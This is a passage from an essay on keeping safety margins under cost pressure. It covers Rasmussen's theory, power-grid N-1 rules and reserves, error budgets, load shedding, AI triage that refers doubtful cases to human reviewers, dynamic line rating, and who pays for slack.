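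An external shock allows a cleaner comparison because poor management can't cause it. Hendricks, Jacobs and Singhal (2020), in *Stock Market Reaction to Supply Chain Disruptions*, used the 2011 earthquake in Japan to study the financial effects of disruption. The pandemic gave the study of Dutch hospitals a similar advantage.

Even when a shock comes from outside, firms have chosen their own level of slack, and cautious managers probably prepare in other ways too. Researchers could better isolate the effect of slack by using the timing of deliveries. When a port closes without warning, some factories have just received a month's parts and others were expecting theirs the next day. If the two groups are otherwise alike but lose different amounts of production, that would be strong evidence that the extra stock caused the difference.

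## Ways to keep a safety margin under pressure

Rasmussen considered three ways to keep work from drifting into an accident. An organisation can widen the margin between normal work and the safety boundary, campaign for safety, or make the boundary visible and teach people to cope near it. He thought the third was the most promising.

### Why Rasmussen preferred a visible boundary

A wider margin tends to shrink again because people adapt to it. Rasmussen cites research in which road users changed their behaviour after getting anti-lock brakes or separate bicycle paths, which offset some of the safety gain. The theory of risk homeostasis holds that people keep the risk they perceive at a steady level. Rasmussen thought drivers respond instead to how well they can still control the car.

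If he was right, an improvement can make driving more dangerous by leaving less room to recover. Suppose a car starts to slide on a bend at 80 km/h and the driver loses control at 100 km/h. New tyres raise these speeds to 110 and 115 km/h. For a driver who always speeds up until the first slide, the margin for recovery shrinks from 20 km/h to 5 km/h.

People don't always use up the whole margin that safety features add. Deaths per mile driven have fallen steeply in most rich countries since the 1970s, as cars and roads gained such features.

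Because safety campaigns work only while they last, Rasmussen favored making the limit of safe operation visible. He argued that working close to a known limit may be both safer and more efficient than demanding a large margin that decays unpredictably. Engineers could calculate the limit for well-structured systems such as power plants, but finding it for less structured work was still a research problem. People also need to know how close they are to the limit, since, as he wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

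In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen found that existing safety efforts aimed to weaken the pressures, tighten the marginal boundary or push the real boundary further away. Hardly anyone tried to locate the operating point or limit how far it could jump. Cook and Rasmussen doubted that stricter limits would help much while people disagreed about where the organisation was operating, and they saw the hiding of hospital beds as a sign of that disagreement.

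### Rules that keep capacity in reserve

Grid operators measure how close they are to a limit. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single major component. If three identical lines connect two cities, each can carry at most 67% of its limit, so that the other two can carry the full load if one fails. With ten lines, each can carry up to 90%. Software simulates the loss of each component every few minutes, so operators can see that the margin is too small before anything fails.

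Operators also keep generating capacity in reserve for sudden losses and forecast errors. De Vos, Stevens and colleagues tested machine learning for deciding how much reserve Belgium needs in *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*. According to *Addressing Imbalance Risk with Reserves and Flexibility Options* (2024), studies have repeatedly found that adjusting reserves to conditions saves money on some days and improves reliability on others.

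Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 100 megawatts on calm days and 300 on stormy days, and the two are equally common. A fixed reserve of 466 megawatts is almost always enough on calm days but falls short 6% of the time on stormy days. Holding 233 megawatts on calm days and 699 on stormy days cuts the overall shortage rate from 3% to 1% with the same average reserve.

A target such as a 1% chance of shortage treats a shortage of 10 megawatts the same as one of 2,000. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) therefore uses a measure that also rises when extreme errors become larger. A reserve also can't help customers if the power lines between them are full.

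The N-1 rule requires a power grid to keep running after any single failure on a list that operators simulate. Operators can depart from the rule in an emergency, but they have to restore the margin afterwards. The rule also becomes less protective, and less noticeably so, when the list isn't updated as the grid changes. For example, a shared fault that disables several plants counts as a single loss only if someone has listed it.

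Online services can check their reserves with failure drills. If a company runs three data centres at 60% of capacity and switches one off, the other two run at 90%. If all three had been running at 70%, the remaining two would need 105% of their capacity. Netflix made such drills famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours. Engineers learn from drills whether a backup works, and they get the practice that Bainbridge feared automation would take away.

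A drill measures how well a service copes with a failure and how long it takes to recover. The team that runs the service can often postpone the drill or move it to a quiet hour, when it is easier to pass. If traffic halves at night, data centres that would fail at 70% load pass easily at 35%.

### Error budgets and load shedding

An error budget, a method Google popularised, sets how much a service may fail. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, developers can keep releasing new features. Once it runs out, they stop all releases except urgent repairs until the service is back within its target.

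Both sides agree to the rule before they have a particular release to argue about, so this counter-gradient doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm for safety. But executives can usually grant exceptions, and a company can lower the target or stop counting certain failures. The method also treats unused budget as permission to take more risk, so it deliberately keeps the operating point near the limit.

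An error budget measures failures that have already happened, so it is of little use for detecting lost slack. An outage as long as the one at AWS in October 2025 would use up about 20 months of a 99.9% budget, possibly after a year in which little of the budget was used. A clean record could even be a bad sign, as in the simulated grid where suppressing small blackouts made large ones more common.

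Load shedding limits the damage once slack has run out. The system measures its queue and refuses some work so that it can finish the rest. The server described earlier stayed overloaded after a five-second fault because users kept retrying. If it immediately refused any request it couldn't answer within a second, it would recover in about five seconds, because users stop retrying once they get an answer.

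The system also needs a way to determine which work to refuse, and each team has a reason to call its own work essential. If 90% of requests are marked top priority and the system must refuse half of all requests, it must refuse at least 44% of the top-priority ones. Managers can also exempt important customers. Waymo did something similar to shedding load when it stopped its San Francisco service before a storm.

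### Limits with a stated probability

An engineer can keep an optimiser from running up to a limit by requiring its plan to stay within the limit with a stated probability, such as 99%. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a 99% requirement means the plan must stay 2.33 standard deviations short of the limit. Zhou, Graf and Dvorkin (2025) apply this method to power lines in *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty*, and consider it more transparent and less wasteful than a fixed margin.

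Whoever sets the permitted failure rate controls the safety margin. Raising that rate from 1% to 2% cuts the margin by only 12% but doubles the number of violations.

The stated probability is also only as accurate as the assumptions about errors. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that real errors in data from Nord Pool, a European power exchange, are skewed and have heavy tails. If errors follow a common heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a margin meant to fail 0.1% of the time fails about 0.6% of the time, even if the planner has the standard deviation right. The probability limit also usually applies to each line separately. If 100 lines each have an independent 1% chance of exceeding their limits, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

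### Sending more cases to people

In fraud detection and content moderation, AI often decides the easy cases and sends doubtful ones to people. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, modelled what should happen when the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because fraudsters change their methods. The AI gives each case a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system sends the case to a person if

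expected harm if the AI decides ≥ cost of a review + cost of lengthening the queue

As the queue grows, the last term grows too, so people should see only the riskier cases. When the AI becomes less reliable, the expected harm increases, which is a reason to send people more cases. But a place in the queue also becomes more valuable, because more of the cases still to come will need one.

Wang and Rachev prove that the system should send more cases to people if, for every risk score and queue length, the increase in harm is at least as large as the increase in the cost of lengthening the queue. In their simulation, the expected harm from a case with score s is 50s² while the AI is reliable and 100s² while it isn't. For a score of 0 the harm doesn't increase, so the condition fails if the cost of lengthening the queue rises even slightly. The simulated system still sent more cases to people,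 so the policy can be right when the condition fails, but the proof doesn't cover that situation.

The reviewers also need spare time. Suppose they can handle 6 cases a minute, and safety requires them to see 4 a minute while the AI is reliable and 9 a minute during the fifth of the time when it isn't. The average is 5 a minute. The paper's other main condition is that this average stays below the reviewers' capacity, so that the queue doesn't grow forever. In this example, meeting that condition requires the reviewers to be free a third of the time in normal periods.

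A team cut to a capacity of 4.5 cases a minute would still keep up while the AI was reliable. But with the AI's usual share of bad periods, cases would arrive at an average of 5 a minute, and the queue would grow without limit unless the AI decided cases that people were supposed to see. Reviewers could fill their reserve time with work they can drop at once, so keeping a reserve doesn't require them to sit idle. But if they are already fully occupied with necessary reviews, sending them more cases only makes the queue longer.

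An average can also hide long waits. In the example, a 5-minute unreliable period creates a backlog of 15 cases, while an 8-hour period creates one of 1,440 and the last case waits four hours, even if the AI is still unreliable only a fifth of the time overall.

Wang and Rachev's simulation compared three policies:

| Policy | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
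| Threshold responds to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold responds to the queue and the AI's reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Almost all of the saving came from responding to the queue, although also responding to reliability nearly halved the severe errors. The fixed threshold was a weak baseline because it sent the five reviewers so little work. They had an average of only 0.22 cases waiting or under review, so they were idle more than 95% of the time. Spare reviewer time protects against errors only if the AI sends reviewers the dangerous cases.

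In the model, the system always detects when the AI has become less reliable, and reviewers never tire or make mistakes. Both assumptions are optimistic. Reviewers at the software company that doubled its output responded to a heavier load partly by approving more changes without comment.

### The best case for a smaller margin

Software can most safely reduce a margin that exists only because nobody could measure the real limit. Overhead power lines are an example. Current heats the wire, making it stretch and sag toward the ground, so utilities traditionally give each line a fixed limit on current, based on hot weather with little wind. On most days the wind cools the line enough that it could safely carry more. Dynamic line rating replaces the fixed limit with one computed from the weather at the time or from sensors on the line.

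T&D World's *One Year Later* reports that a pilot line at Great River Energy, a Minnesota utility, could carry an average of 211 megavolt-amperes (a unit of electrical power) in summer 2024, 49% more than its fixed rating of 142. The gain reached 63% in the hot evening hours when demand peaks. However, a connected utility's equipment limited the line to 173, so only 31 of the extra 69 megavolt-amperes were usable. Employees of Great River Energy and its supplier, Heimdall Power, wrote the article. Gains elsewhere have been smaller. Zhou and colleagues cite annual averages of up to 12% at Oncor in Texas.

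The dynamic rating at Great River was below the fixed one 2 to 3% of the time. This is the strongest part of the case for dynamic ratings, because an operator following the fixed rating could have unknowingly overloaded the line in those hours. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (Kim, Dvorkin and Kim, 2025) found a similar figure, about 3%, by applying historical weather to a synthetic Texas grid. A measured limit can therefore allow more power on most days and less on the dangerous ones. Adjusting for temperature alone doesn't achieve this, because cool air raises the rating even when the wind that the rating assumes isn't blowing (*An Empirical Analysis of the Operational Efficiencies and Risks*, 2021).

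Operators plan a day ahead, so they also need forecasts. In Kim and colleagues' test, single-value forecasts were often too high. Their cautious AI forecast, designed to be too high only 5% of the time, averaged 16% below the true rating, compared with 20% below for an older method. The AI forecast therefore left less capacity unused at the same intended risk.

But the 5% rate of overestimates is higher than the 3% for the fixed rating. Kim and colleagues chose that setting because it gave their model its lowest total cost, so the increase is what we would expect from Rasmussen's cost gradient. Operators in the simulation could correct the plan once they knew the true rating, so the overestimates didn't have to overload a line.

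Measurements can also miss the weakest point. EPRI notes that the rating differs for each span between towers, and a sheltered span may be much hotter than the one with the sensor. Barlet, Engel and Marmillo (2026) report in *Hyperlocal forecasting with sensor feedback for reduced uncertainty in dynamic line rating* that sensor feedback cut the average rating error by 40.6%. They work for LineVision, which sells such systems.

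Some safeguards leave less margin than they appear to. *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment* (2025) simulates a rule that limits each line to 80% of its forecast rating, or to its fixed rating if that is higher. On a hot, still day, a line's true limit can fall below its fixed rating, but the rule still allows loading up to the fixed rating. Falling back on fixed ratings when sensors fail has the same weakness.

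Using the extra capacity also removes unplanned protection. Suppose a line has a fixed rating of 100 but can carry 150. If it is carrying 100 and several failures elsewhere add 40, it survives. If operators have already raised its load to 130, the same failures overload it. A drop in the wind can lower the ratings of many lines and cut the output of wind farms at the same time, so Zhou and colleagues include this correlation in their model. Sudden downgrades also give operators more to do. *Integration of New Technology Considering the Trade-Offs Between Operational Benefits and Risks* measures how often they happen and how large they are, so that a utility can weigh them against the extra capacity.

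Dynamic line rating is still a good case for a smaller margin, provided operators keep enough reserve for several failures at once. The line's limit is physical, instruments can check it continuously, and operators can reduce the load when the limit falls. Hospitals have no comparable instrument for measuring how close their staff are to a fatal mistake.

### Who pays for slack

The owner of a power line often has little reason to measure its limit. Zhou and colleagues explain that most of the benefit of measuring it goes to electricity customers and other companies in the market. Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Line Rating (DLR)* adds that American utilities earn a return on capital investments but often not on software and cloud services.

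A company pays for slack every day, but much of the loss from a collapse falls on other people. Suppose a reserve costs a company $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a collapse from 5% to 1%. A collapse would do $1 billion of damage, $200 million of it to the company. The reserve prevents an average of $40 million of damage a year, but only $8 million of that would have fallen on the company. After paying for the reserve, society as a whole is $30 million a year better off on average, while the company is $2 million worse off. An optimiser set to minimise the company's own costs would therefore correctly remove the reserve.

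Liability can close this gap by making the company pay for more of the damage. In the example, the reserve becomes profitable once the company pays more than $250 million of the damage from each collapse. IndiGo's fine was about 1% of that. But a company with $150 million in assets can't pay $250 million, so bankruptcy limits the incentive. Courts also have to decide whether missing slack caused the harm, which is often unclear even to investigators. And a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to record near misses or measure its margins, which makes the boundary harder to see.

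A mandatory buffer takes effect before anything fails, and it protects careful companies from cheaper rivals. If crews account for 10% of an airline's costs, keeping 5% more of them raises total costs by 0.5%. An airline that does this alone might lose customers to competitors, but if every airline has to do it, fares rise slightly across the industry.

Regulators that require a buffer tend to specify what they can count, such as beds, when the real shortage may be nurses' time. They also have to say who may use the buffer and how soon the owner must refill it, because a hospital that must keep ten beds empty at all times effectively has ten fewer beds. When a crisis makes the rule burdensome, the regulator may come under pressure to suspend it, as India's aviation regulator did with its limit on night landings.

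Grid operators often pay power plants to stand ready, and customers share the cost through their bills. This gives plant owners a financial reason to keep spare capacity. The operator still has to test the plants, because otherwise an owner could collect the payments while letting the equipment decay.
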